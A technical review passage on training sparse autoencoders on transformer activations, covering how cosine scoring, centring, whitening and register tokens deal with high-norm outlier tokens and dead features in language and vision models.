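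The same work suggests how an autoencoder could fail so badly on extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan trained some TopK autoencoders without any tokens above ten times the median norm, then tested them on all tokens. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was −2.5 on GPT-2 and −5.4 on Gemma-2-2B, although the GPT-2 autoencoders did as well as the standard ones on ordinary tokens. An autoencoder trained on extreme tokens learns to reconstruct them because they dominate its loss. Delisle and Tan's standard dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance with those tokens included.

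A rough calculation for Qwen3-8B gives errors of the right size. Suppose a token's norm is so large that every feature with a positive cosine exceeds the threshold. With 65,536 random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines add up to 16, and half of that comes from features with positive cosines. If the encoder and decoder rows match and have length 1, the autoencoder then reconstructs the token at about eight times its original norm. So the −184 looks like what a dictionary would produce if it had trained on few or none of these tokens.

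### Whether the unpaired features detect norm

If that reading is right, many of the 55,789 unpaired features may be ordinary features that misfire on attention sinks, rather than features that learned to detect norm. A few tokens with 48 times the average norm can dominate a correlation, so two features could activate alike on every ordinary token and still fail the matching test.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this interpretation. Naihin and Stambler trained one autoencoder with each score on 50 million tokens, then swapped the scores without changing the weights.

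| Score in training | Score at test time | FVE | Single-feature probing accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner product | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Inner product | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Probing accuracy depended on the score used at test time, regardless of which score the dictionary was trained with. The standard dictionary must therefore already have contained good enough directions for these concepts. At least at 50 million tokens, this conflicts with the claim that most of the gain comes from features the standard dictionary never learned. It fits better with the idea that token norm distorts the readings of features already in the dictionary.

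This suggests that someone with an existing dictionary could easily try scoring its features by cosine when looking for concepts, while keeping the original score for reconstruction. Naihin and Stambler warn that switching to the cosine score makes the dictionary a worse autoencoder, as the lower FVE shows, and they recommend training with the cosine score from the start. Training for another 10 million tokens after a switch restored the FVE but hardly changed the feature directions.

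### Other selection rules

In the abstract on the conference website, Naihin and Stambler attribute the problem to BatchTopK, but their tests show gains under other rules too. The table gives probing accuracy after 50 million tokens. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values for each token, including negative ones.

| Selection rule | Inner product | Inner product, encoder rows of length 1 | Cosine |
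| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.530 | Not tested | 0.648 |
| TopK | 0.731 | 0.645 | 0.802 |
| AbsTopK | 0.690 | 0.668 | 0.827 |

Cosine scoring adds 12 points under BatchTopK, 7 under TopK and 14 under AbsTopK. A smaller gain under TopK than under BatchTopK is expected, because tokens no longer compete with each other. Giving the encoder rows length 1 kept more features in use but did not improve probing.

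The TopK row uses an inner product with encoder rows of length 1, which ranks a token's features almost exactly as cosine scoring does, since only the biases can change the order. Yet its accuracy was 16 points lower, so the ranking within a token can't be the direct cause. The remaining difference is that TopK's feature strengths grow with the token's norm, both during training and when the probe reads them. A feature that is weakly present on a long token then looks the same as one that is strongly present on a short token.

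Accuracies from different experiments are not comparable. With BatchTopK, 50 million tokens and apparently the same settings, inner-product scoring gave an accuracy of 0.530 in this test, 0.694 in the score swap and 0.731 in a test of different sparsity budgets. The table is therefore poor evidence that TopK beats BatchTopK by 20 points. The advantage of cosine scoring is more stable, at 7 to 12 points in all three experiments.

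### Where the advantage shrinks

Cosine scoring did not make individual features easier to interpret. Naihin and Stambler had a language model describe 1,000 features per dictionary from the texts where they fired most strongly, then use each description to predict where the feature would fire. About a fifth of the features in each dictionary passed this test. For obvious concepts such as Python code and French text, both types of dictionary had a feature that fired selectively, so the gain from cosine scoring lies in less prominent concepts.

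The gain also varies between models. It was 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B and averaged 5.3, 11.7 and 9.2 points on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Naihin and Stambler attribute the small gain on Gemma to its vectors having only 2,304 coordinates. But Qwen3-4B has just 2,560 and had the largest average gain, so the number of coordinates alone is not a good explanation.

The type of normalization matters more for vision transformers. Naihin and Stambler removed single feature directions from a model's activations and checked whether the cosine or the inner product better predicted how much the model's output changed. In Qwen3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, the cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of features at layer 9 and 78% at layer 27. In Pythia-2.8B, which uses layer normalization, the share fell from nearly 100% at layer 8 to 40% at layer 24. It fell similarly in two other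 models with layer normalization.

Naihin and Stambler suggest that layer normalization preserves some information about norm because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. But layer normalization removes a token's overall scale just as RMSNorm does, so the cause must be something else, perhaps a correlation between norm and direction in these models. They leave the question open, and they trained their autoencoders for these models on only 5 million tokens.

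The last weakness of cosine scoring is its sensitivity to changes in norm. When Naihin and Stambler multiplied activations by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, the FVE fell by 4.5 to 5.8 points with cosine scoring and by 1.8 to 3.4 with the inner product. Under the inner product, doubling a token's norm roughly doubles its feature strengths and therefore the length of its reconstruction. With an exponent of 0.26, the strengths rise by only 20%, so the reconstruction is far too short. Storing each token's norm and rescaling the reconstruction avoids this. Naihin and Stambler tested this method with pure cosine scores, and its probing accuracy was 0.783 in a single run.

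### Evidence from vision transformers

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of cosine scoring on a vision transformer, and Naihin and Stambler make no claim about vision. Their results were weakest with layer normalization, which standard vision transformers use. But the competition under BatchTopK depends only on the spread of norms, which can be large in vision models too.

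The nearest evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who trained BatchTopK autoencoders with ordinary inner products on patches from layer 8 of DINOv2-B. The largest patch norm at that layer was 57 times the median, although Baxevanakis and colleagues had found no outliers at the model's output. The first principal component accounted for 96.2% of the variance. The autoencoders explained 98.7% of the total variance but missed 34.3% of the variance outside that component.

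Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B but by only about 3% in DINOv2-B, from 34.3% to 33.3% of the variance, so the gain on a language model is a poor guide to the gain on a vision transformer.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) avoids the competition between token types by training separate autoencoders for the registers, high-norm patches and ordinary patches of DINOv2. But it divides activations by a constant, so norm still affects the scores within each group.

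A direct test would train three BatchTopK autoencoders on the same DINOv2 patches: one with the inner product, one with a learned exponent, and one with the inner product on tokens rescaled to norm 1. It should measure FVE, probing accuracy and the average number of active features separately for ordinary and outlier patches. The third autoencoder is worth including because rescaling also removes the norm from the score and needs no new encoder. Delisle and Tan found that rescaling did not improve reconstruction with TopK on GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B, but Naihin and Stambler found that cosine scoring improved only probing, not reconstruction. If rescaling gave the same probing gain on DINOv2, it would be the simpler choice.

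## Features that never fire, and centring the activations

Rescaling tokens does not remove outlier dimensions, the coordinates that are large on every token. These dimensions can leave most of a dictionary's features dead before training starts. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on many kinds of model. They found almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Many networks, especially in biology and vision, had 50 to 95% dead features. Since the settings were identical, the differences had to come from the activations.

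### The constant part of a score

Before training, an autoencoder's biases are zero, and a feature's score on token $x$ is the dot product of its encoder row $w_i$ with $x$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, the score splits into two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the image. Suppose that one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature whose encoder row has 0.01 in that coordinate has about 10 added to its score on every token, and a feature with −0.01 has about 10 subtracted. The varying part has a standard deviation of about 1, so the feature with 0.01 has a positive score on every token and the feature with −0.01 never does.

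A feature can be dead at the start in two ways. It is dead by ReLU if its score is negative on every token, and dead by TopK if its score never ranks among the $k$ highest. Simon and colleagues predict both from one number,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations.

The derivation treats encoder rows as random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The constant parts then follow a normal distribution across features, with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part of one feature's score has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens. Among $N$ tokens, its largest value is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature is dead by ReLU if its constant part is too negative for even this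 value to lift the score above zero. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, which gives

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Under TopK, a positive score isn't enough. When $\gamma$ is high, the features with the largest constant parts win on almost every token, so the others have to exceed the score of the $k$-th best of $n$ features:

$$P(\text{dead by TopK})=\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

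With 100,000 tokens, $C = 4.26$, and with $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k = 2.42$. At $\gamma = 15$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284, so $\Phi(-0.284) \approx 39\%$ of features are dead by ReLU and $\Phi(2.136) \approx 98\%$ are dead in total. Only about 134 of the 8,192 features would ever fire. This matches AlphaFold3, which has a $\gamma$ of about 15 and had 98% of its features dead at the start.

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
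| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

Even a moderate $\gamma$ is therefore costly under TopK.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. The formulas have no fitted parameters. They overestimate the share of dead ReLU features when activations have heavy tails, because a rare extreme token can activate a feature that the formula counts as dead. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest varying part was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3.

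Of the 454 layers, 121 came from vision models: two sizes each of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. All the images came from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so $\gamma$ may differ on ordinary photographs.

### Why tokens need normalizing before the measurement

When outlier tokens are present, $\gamma$ can fail to reveal an outlier dimension. Suppose each of the 250 ordinary patches in the invented image is the sum of a shared offset of length 48 and a perpendicular varying part of length 14, giving a norm of 50. For these patches, $\gamma = 48/14 \approx 3.4$, and the formula predicts that 88% of features will be dead by TopK.

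If the six outliers are instead vectors of the same kind but ten times as long, the length of the mean rises from 48 to 58, but $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ rises from 14 to 70, because variance squares the deviations. $\gamma$ falls to 0.83, and the formula then predicts almost no dead features. The true number doesn't change, because a token's length doesn't affect which of its features TopK keeps.

Simon and colleagues therefore apply layer normalization, without learned gains, to each token before they compute $\gamma$, but still train the autoencoder on the original activations. The correction was largest for vision transformers. In DINOv3-7B, it raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3 and a maximum of 16.9, compared with medians of 2.5 in GPT-2 and 1.1 in ESM3. Without the correction, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and dead features across the layers of DINOv3-7B was −0.61, so the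 layers expected to have the fewest dead features tended to have the most.

The argument holds for TopK but not fully for BatchTopK, which ranks scores across tokens. With BatchTopK, a feature may stay alive only because it fires on a few tokens with very large norms, so it is better to count dead features separately on ordinary patches.

### Slow revival during training

A dead feature receives no gradient, so it can fire only after other parameters change. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, features that had positive scores but ranked too low to fire recovered within about 200,000 steps. The features that fired on every token first grew until they reconstructed the mean, then shrank, which let other features fire.

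Features with negative scores depend on the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ to revive. As the bias approaches $\mu$, the constant part of every score shrinks to zero. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, none of these features revived.

The bias learns slowly because an encoder weight's gradient grows with the size of the input, while the bias's gradient does not. The features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error to train the bias. With $\gamma$ at 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it covered only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of features were still dead.

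The time dead features take to recover also depends on the length of the mean, even at the same $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as long. After equal training, the dead share had fallen to 83% in ESM3 but was still 98% in AlphaFold3. The lower figure of 72% for AlphaFold3 presumably comes from a different training run. Dividing all activations by the same constant shortens the mean without changing $\gamma$, so it should speed up recovery.

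A common remedy is Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead features to rebuild the error that live features leave. AuxK also applies ReLU, so it gives no gradient to features with negative scores, but it can keep small positive scores from falling below zero. When the dominant features shrink, some other features do fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. At $\gamma$ between 10 and 20, many of the features that stay dead started with small positive scores, so AuxK helps a lot. At 30 or more, most of the dead features had negative scores from the start, so AuxK can't train them.

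### Centring

The direct solution is to set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the centre of the activations before training, which is equivalent to subtracting that centre from every token. At the start of training, this reduced the share of dead features from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. After training on layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, around 75% of features were dead without centring, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring.

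The table shows the share of features in vision models that are dead under TopK at the start of training. For each model, it uses the layer where centring left the most dead features.

| Model and layer | Not centred | Centred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-B, layer 1 | 54.9% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 1 | 86.4% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, layer 4 | 61.4% | 0.0% |

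Solving the TopK formula for $\gamma$ gives about 3.2 for the DINOv3-B layer, far below AlphaFold3's 15. AuxK might work on such a layer given enough time, but centring adds almost no computation.

Centring also produced more useful dictionaries. On ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large captured 73. On DINOv3, Simon and colleagues used a separate model, CLIP, to score each feature by the similarity of the images that activate it most strongly. Almost no features had a meaningful score without centring, and most had a nonzero score with it. This difference partly reflects the number of live features, since dead features can't score.

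When there are outlier tokens, the choice of centre affects how many features are dead at the start. In layer 3 of DINOv3-B, 58% of features were dead without centring, 92% after subtracting the ordinary mean, and 0% after subtracting the geometric median. In layer 4 of DINOv3-7B, the shares were 88% without centring, 59% with the mean and 2% with the geometric median.

A few tokens with very large norms can pull the mean far from the ordinary tokens. If six of 256 patches lie 2,500 from the centre of the rest, all in the same direction, they move the mean by $6\times 2{,}500/256\approx 59$. If the ordinary patches vary by about 14, subtracting this mean gives them a new offset about four times as large as their variation. Such distances are realistic given the patch norms Delisle and Tan measured in DINOv2-B.

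The geometric median is the point $m$ that minimises $\sum_i\lVert x_i-m\rVert$. Every token pulls on this point equally, regardless of distance, so six outliers among 256 tokens can barely move it. Simon and colleagues computed it from only 500 tokens. It was close to the mean in 15 of their 19 models. The exceptions were both sizes of DINOv3 and both sizes of the language model ModernBERT.

Many studies use the mean anyway. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean of the training activations so that features describe variation instead of a shared offset, and uses the same mean in every later evaluation. Whichever centre a researcher chooses has to stay fixed and be supplied with the dictionary.

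### When centring is not enough

Even with centring, 73% of features were dead at the start of training on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, and about 58% were still dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations account for 99% of the variance. Features that happen to align with those components have the most variable scores and rank highest on nearly every token.

Simon and colleagues measure this concentration by the effective rank,

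$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, computed after normalizing each token. If all components have equal variance, the effective rank is the number of dimensions. If one component has all the variance, it is 1. For layer 1 of DINOv3-7B, it is 0.12% of the dimensions, or about 5 of 4,096, which fits the 23.5% of features that stayed dead.

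They advise going beyond centring when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. That cutoff includes too many models in their own data. Eight models have a listed layer below it, and centring left more than 20% of features dead in five of them but at most 2.3% in the other three, which include DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion 3.5. A low effective rank is therefore a reason to count dead features after centring, but it doesn't by itself show that another correction is needed.

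Whitening removes the concentration. After centring, it multiplies each activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, so that every direction has the same variance and the coordinates are uncorrelated. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) argues that this also stops training from favouring high-variance directions. In the tests by Simon and colleagues, whitening removed all dead features at the start in every model. Rescaling each coordinate separately did not, because it leaves the coordinates correlated. On Evo1, this rescaling lowered the share of dead features only from 73% to 49%.

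The drawback of whitening is that it changes the loss so that directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, count as much as the main ones. A milder version replaces each $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i^{1-\alpha}$. On Evo1, an $\alpha$ of about 0.6 was enough to remove the dead features.

Delisle and Tan tested whitening on language models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but multiplied total error by 2.4. On the other three models, the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 2%. Their version probably did little real whitening on Qwen2.5-7B. To avoid amplifying noise, they added a ten-thousandth of the largest $\lambda_i$ to every $\lambda_i$. The dominant direction has about 99.9% of the variance, so this constant is about 8% of all the remaining variance. Few if any other directions have that much, so the procedure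 shrank the dominant direction and left the others close to their original proportions. A constant based on the median $\lambda_i$ would avoid this in layers with outlier tokens.

Subspace initialization starts the features in directions where the data vary, without changing the data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) developed it for the outputs of attention layers in language models, in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They choose random decoder directions, project them onto the leading principal components, and copy the result to the encoder. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary of 1 million features, combining this method with SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates only features with a nonzero gradient, reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. Without SparseAdam, many features stayed dead at that size.

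The method is less suited to activations dominated by a few components, as in Evo1, because the 768 components that Wang and colleagues keep by default still include the dominant ones. Keeping only one or two components reduces the number of dead features, but every feature in the dictionary then starts on the same line or in the same plane. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit where the activations are not low-rank.

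The two papers' effective ranks are not comparable. Wang and colleagues report about 60% for attention outputs and call that low, but they compute $p_i$ from singular values, which are the square roots of the variances. If one direction in a 768-dimensional space has 96% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 0.2% of the dimensions when computed from variances and 56% when computed from singular values, so a 2% cutoff only makes sense with variances.

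Having no dead features doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on centred DINOv2-B activations, and all 6,144 of their features were alive. But the autoencoders missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, and only 29% of the features had a close match in a second training run.

### A practical case: Bird-MAE

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of the features in a TopK autoencoder were dead from the start. The autoencoder was trained on activations from Bird-MAE, a transformer for birdsong recordings that divides its input into patches, as a vision transformer does. A histogram of the activations from 300,000 tokens had a second cluster far to the right, made up entirely of values from coordinate 296 of 1,024. This coordinate ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10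 and 10. It was normal after the patch embedding and jumped to about 2,200 in the first feed-forward step.

Values in that range can't have a standard deviation of more than a third of their mean, so $\gamma$ must be at least about 3, even if every other coordinate varies by 10. At $\gamma = 3$, the formula predicts that 84% of features are dead for $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$.

OSU NLP Group solved the problem by recording activations after the layer normalization that precedes the feed-forward step, and recommends this approach in general. Simon and colleagues found that layer normalization did not solve the problem. On ESM3, normalizing each token reduced dead features to about 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without correction. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, most features stayed dead.

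The results are compatible because the model's own normalization includes learned gains. For a token with 3,500 in coordinate 296 and values of about 5 elsewhere, plain normalization gives about 32 and 0.05, so the outlier is still 700 times as large as the rest. In Bird-MAE, the learned gain for coordinate 296 is close to zero, so multiplying by it removes the outlier. The advice therefore depends on the layer's gains, which are easy to inspect. Gains can also enlarge an outlier, as they do for the first token in Qwen3-4B.

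Centring alone might not have been enough for Bird-MAE. If coordinate 296 is spread evenly over its range, its standard deviation is about 600. If each of the other coordinates has a standard deviation of 5, coordinate 296 would still account for 93% of the variance after centring, so a few features could dominate the ranking. Recording after the normalization avoids this, but the dictionary then describes the input to one feed-forward step. Its reconstructions can't go directly back into the residual stream, because the normalization discards the length of each token's vector. OSU NLP Group doesn't report the share of dead features after the change or compare the change with centring or whitening, so the evidence supports calling it a working solution, but not the best one.

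It also calls DINOv3 "well-behaved", based on layer 14 of the Large model. But in the early layers of two other sizes of DINOv3, most features were dead at the start without centring, so each layer needs its own measurements.

### Checks for a new layer

The following order puts the cheap measurements first. Everything before the last step needs only one batch of activations and no training.

1. Plot the token norms, then normalize each token and compute $\gamma$. List the coordinates with the largest mean relative to their standard deviation. If $\gamma$ is below about 1, few features should be dead because of the mean.
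2. Compute the mean and the geometric median of the original activations. If they differ clearly in length or direction, outlier tokens have distorted the mean. Set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the median in either case.
3. Compute the effective rank from variances, both with and without normalizing each token. Bird-MAE shows why both are useful: normalization makes coordinate 296 nearly constant and so hides how much it varies in the original activations.
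4. Create an untrained autoencoder with the intended size and selection rule, and run it on 100,000 tokens. Count the dead features on all patches and on ordinary patches alone. This count includes causes that $\gamma$ misses, so it should decide whether to go further.
5. If many features are still dead after centring, look at the gains of the next layer normalization. Record after it if they suppress the outlier and the dictionary doesn't need to rebuild the residual stream. Otherwise, try partial whitening and increase $\alpha$ until the features fire.
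6. Keep counting during training. Features can die later from a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 killed about 80% of features even though centring had left none dead at the start. Lower the penalty or the learning rate in that case, since the centring has already done its job.

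## Moving the outliers out of the image patches

The corrections so far change either the vision model's recorded activations or the autoencoder. Another approach is to change the model itself so that its patches don't become outliers. The options range from training a new model with register tokens to making a small edit at inference that needs no training.

### Registers added before training

Darcet and colleagues reasoned that if a model overwrites background patches because it needs room for internal computation, it should stop overwriting them once it has room elsewhere. They therefore added a few register tokens to the sequence, as an earlier translation model, the Memory Transformer, had done. A register takes part in attention in every layer, but the training loss doesn't use its output directly. The gradient reaches a register only through the tokens that attend to it, so training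 alone determines what it holds.

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 (Large), DeiT-III (Base) and OpenCLIP (Base) with and without registers. With registers, none of the three models had high-norm patches at the output. The registers had high norms instead, and in DINOv2 these norms seemed to take only a few distinct values, a pattern the researchers did not explain.

The table shows each score without and with registers. The first three columns come from linear models trained on frozen features. The segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The last column is the share of images in which LOST, the algorithm that first revealed the outliers, draws a box that matches a real object.

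| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation, mIoU | NYUd depth error (lower is better) | Object discovery, VOC 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Only object discovery changed much. LOST compares patches with each other and starts from the one that resembles the fewest others, so it is likely to start from an outlier by mistake. A trained linear layer, by contrast, can learn to discount the few patches that carry no local content. Even with registers, DINOv2 scored lower on object discovery than the original DINO, which scored 61.9.

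OpenCLIP is the exception because Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on its attention values instead of its output tokens. The value projection in that model already filters out the outliers, so the registers had none left to remove. The residual stream isn't filtered this way, so the outliers still affect a dictionary trained on it.

Darcet and colleagues tried 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers in DINOv2 and found that one was enough to remove the visible artifacts from its attention maps. The first register also brought most of the benefit on segmentation and depth estimation. Performance on those tasks peaked at an intermediate number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more. They settled on four, which increases computation by less than 2%, compared with up to 6% for sixteen.

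Adding registers hardly changed the ordinary patches. A linear probe recovered the position of 66.3% of them in a model without registers and 65.8% of all patches in a model with four registers. The error in reconstructing the patches' pixels was 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with them. So registers mainly restore local content to the roughly 2% of patches that would otherwise have lost it.

### Register neurons and test-time registers

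Many published models have no registers, and retraining a large model is expensive. Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register to a trained model without retraining it. Their method builds on their finding that outliers arise in a feed-forward step. A *neuron* is one entry in the hidden layer of that step. The model multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed output direction and adds the result to the token's vector. In the layer where outliers appear, fewer than 10 neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and fewer than 25 in DINOv2-L were consistently very active on the most extreme patch.

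To find such *register neurons* automatically, Jiang and colleagues run $M$ images through the model and use a norm cutoff to list the outlier positions $O_i$ in each image. For neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$, they compute

$$s_{\ell,n}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_{\ell,n}(i,p),$$

where $a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$ of image $i$. They search the layers up to roughly the point where outliers appear and keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2-L.

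This average leaves out ordinary patches, so a neuron that is very active on every patch would also rank high, and editing it would damage the whole image. That doesn't seem to have happened in these two models, judging by their results. On a new model, subtracting each neuron's average over ordinary patches would guard against this with little extra computation.

The edit itself has four steps:

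1. Add one extra token to the input, with all coordinates set to zero.
2. For each register neuron, find its highest activation on any token.
3. Write that value at the extra token, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.
4. Run the rest of the model as usual.

The extra token, called a *test-time register*, then takes on the high norm and the attention that the outliers had attracted, and the patches keep ordinary norms. When Jiang and colleagues edited random neurons instead of the register neurons, the outliers stayed where they were, even if they gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. In OpenCLIP, the output directions of the register neurons have large weights in the same few coordinates, such as 408 and 579. This fits the finding that massive activations in vision transformers occur in fixed coordinates.

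The next table compares three versions of DINOv2-L. The last two rows show how well the CLS token's attention map separates the object from the background.

| Measure | Original | Trained registers | Test-time register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| ADE20k segmentation, mIoU | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| NYUd depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
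| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Object discovery, COCO 20k | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Attention map, mIoU | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Attention map, pixel accuracy | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |

On VOC 2007, the edit achieves 90% of the improvement that trained registers bring. For the attention maps, the model with trained registers has the lowest mIoU but the highest pixel accuracy. That model was trained separately, so small differences in any row may come from the training run rather than the registers.

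OpenCLIP gained less. Its object discovery score on VOC 2007 went from 30.8 to 30.9, as expected from Darcet and colleagues' result. The attention map's mIoU rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but its pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2. Accuracy on zero-shot classification, in which the model matches images to class names without further training, stayed at 71.3%. Zero-shot classification is a stricter test than a linear probe because no trained layer can compensate for a shift in the features.

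When Jiang and colleagues removed the high activations by setting the register neurons to zero, without adding a token to hold them, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They restored it to 71.3% with an *attention bias*, a fixed key and value added to each attention head, which they computed by averaging a test-time register's keys and values over 1,000 images. With the bias, no token had a high norm in any layer. The bias is the same for every image, so zero-shot classification in this model doesn't seem to depend on anything the outliers hold about the current image. Jiang and colleagues call this variant preliminary and tested it only on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

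A single test-time register works nearly as well as several. Spreading the activations over five registers barely changed their contribution to the other tokens (cosine similarity of 0.985). Trained registers are harder to condense. When Jiang and colleagues merged four of them into one by keeping the largest value in each coordinate, the similarity was 0.834, so trained registers appear to do more than hold large values.

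### Fine-tuning and distillation

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, repaired the largest DINOv2 model by changing a small part of its weights. They first measured its patches on 500 ImageNet images. Outlier patches had an average norm of 434, compared with 57.6 for the others, and they all pointed in nearly the same direction. Two outliers in the same image were 3.1 degrees apart on average, and the average outliers of two different images were 5.5 degrees apart. By comparison, two patches in the same image were typically 72.8 degrees apart.

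Wang and colleagues conclude that outliers contain almost no information about the image, contrary to Darcet and colleagues. The angles don't show who is right, because two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart still differ by a vector of length 42, nearly three quarters of an ordinary token's norm. A difference that large could be enough for a linear probe to find the image's class, even though one dictionary feature could account for most of each outlier's length.

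They explain the shared direction by the fact that repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix turns it towards one direction and can make it grow without limit. They approximated each layer by a matrix, assuming that the image has only one token and ignoring the rescaling in layer normalization, and multiplied the matrices of successive layers. From about layer 20, the direction that the product amplifies most was very close to that of the real outliers. The calculation uses only the weights, so it predicts the direction of an outlier but not which patch will become one.

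The repair checks the layers in order, starting from the first, for tokens that lie unusually close to the predicted direction. In the first layer with at least three such tokens, it trains the model to move each one towards a weighted average of its neighbours. Training changes only the singular values of the weight matrices, which set how strongly each matrix amplifies particular directions. It covers only the 10 layers up to that point and leaves the query and key matrices unchanged. Training took about six hours on one graphics card with 30,000 images.

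The restrictions are necessary. Training the singular values and biases of all linear layers reduced nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 83.5% to 6.6%. With the restrictions, accuracy stayed at 83.5%, and segmentation on ADE20k rose from 48.8 to 51.1 mIoU, compared with 49.0 for the version with trained registers. Depth estimation improved with a linear layer but got slightly worse with a more complex decoder.

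Some outliers may remain when a dictionary is trained on the repaired model, because the repair training stops once at least three quarters of recent images have fewer than three outliers in every layer. A repaired token also learns to resemble its surroundings, and the loss does not require it to describe its own patch. This is harmless in a clear sky, but if the patch contains a small bird, the bird could be missing from the feature maps.

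Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, add registers to an already trained model by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Both start as copies of the trained model. The frozen teacher receives ten versions of each image, most of them shifted or mirrored. The method moves the teacher's features back to their original places and averages them. Averaging partly cancels out the artifacts because they don't move with the image content. The student has 16 new registers and learns to produce the averaged features from a single image. Apart from the registers, training changes only the patch embedding, the position embeddings and the last layer.

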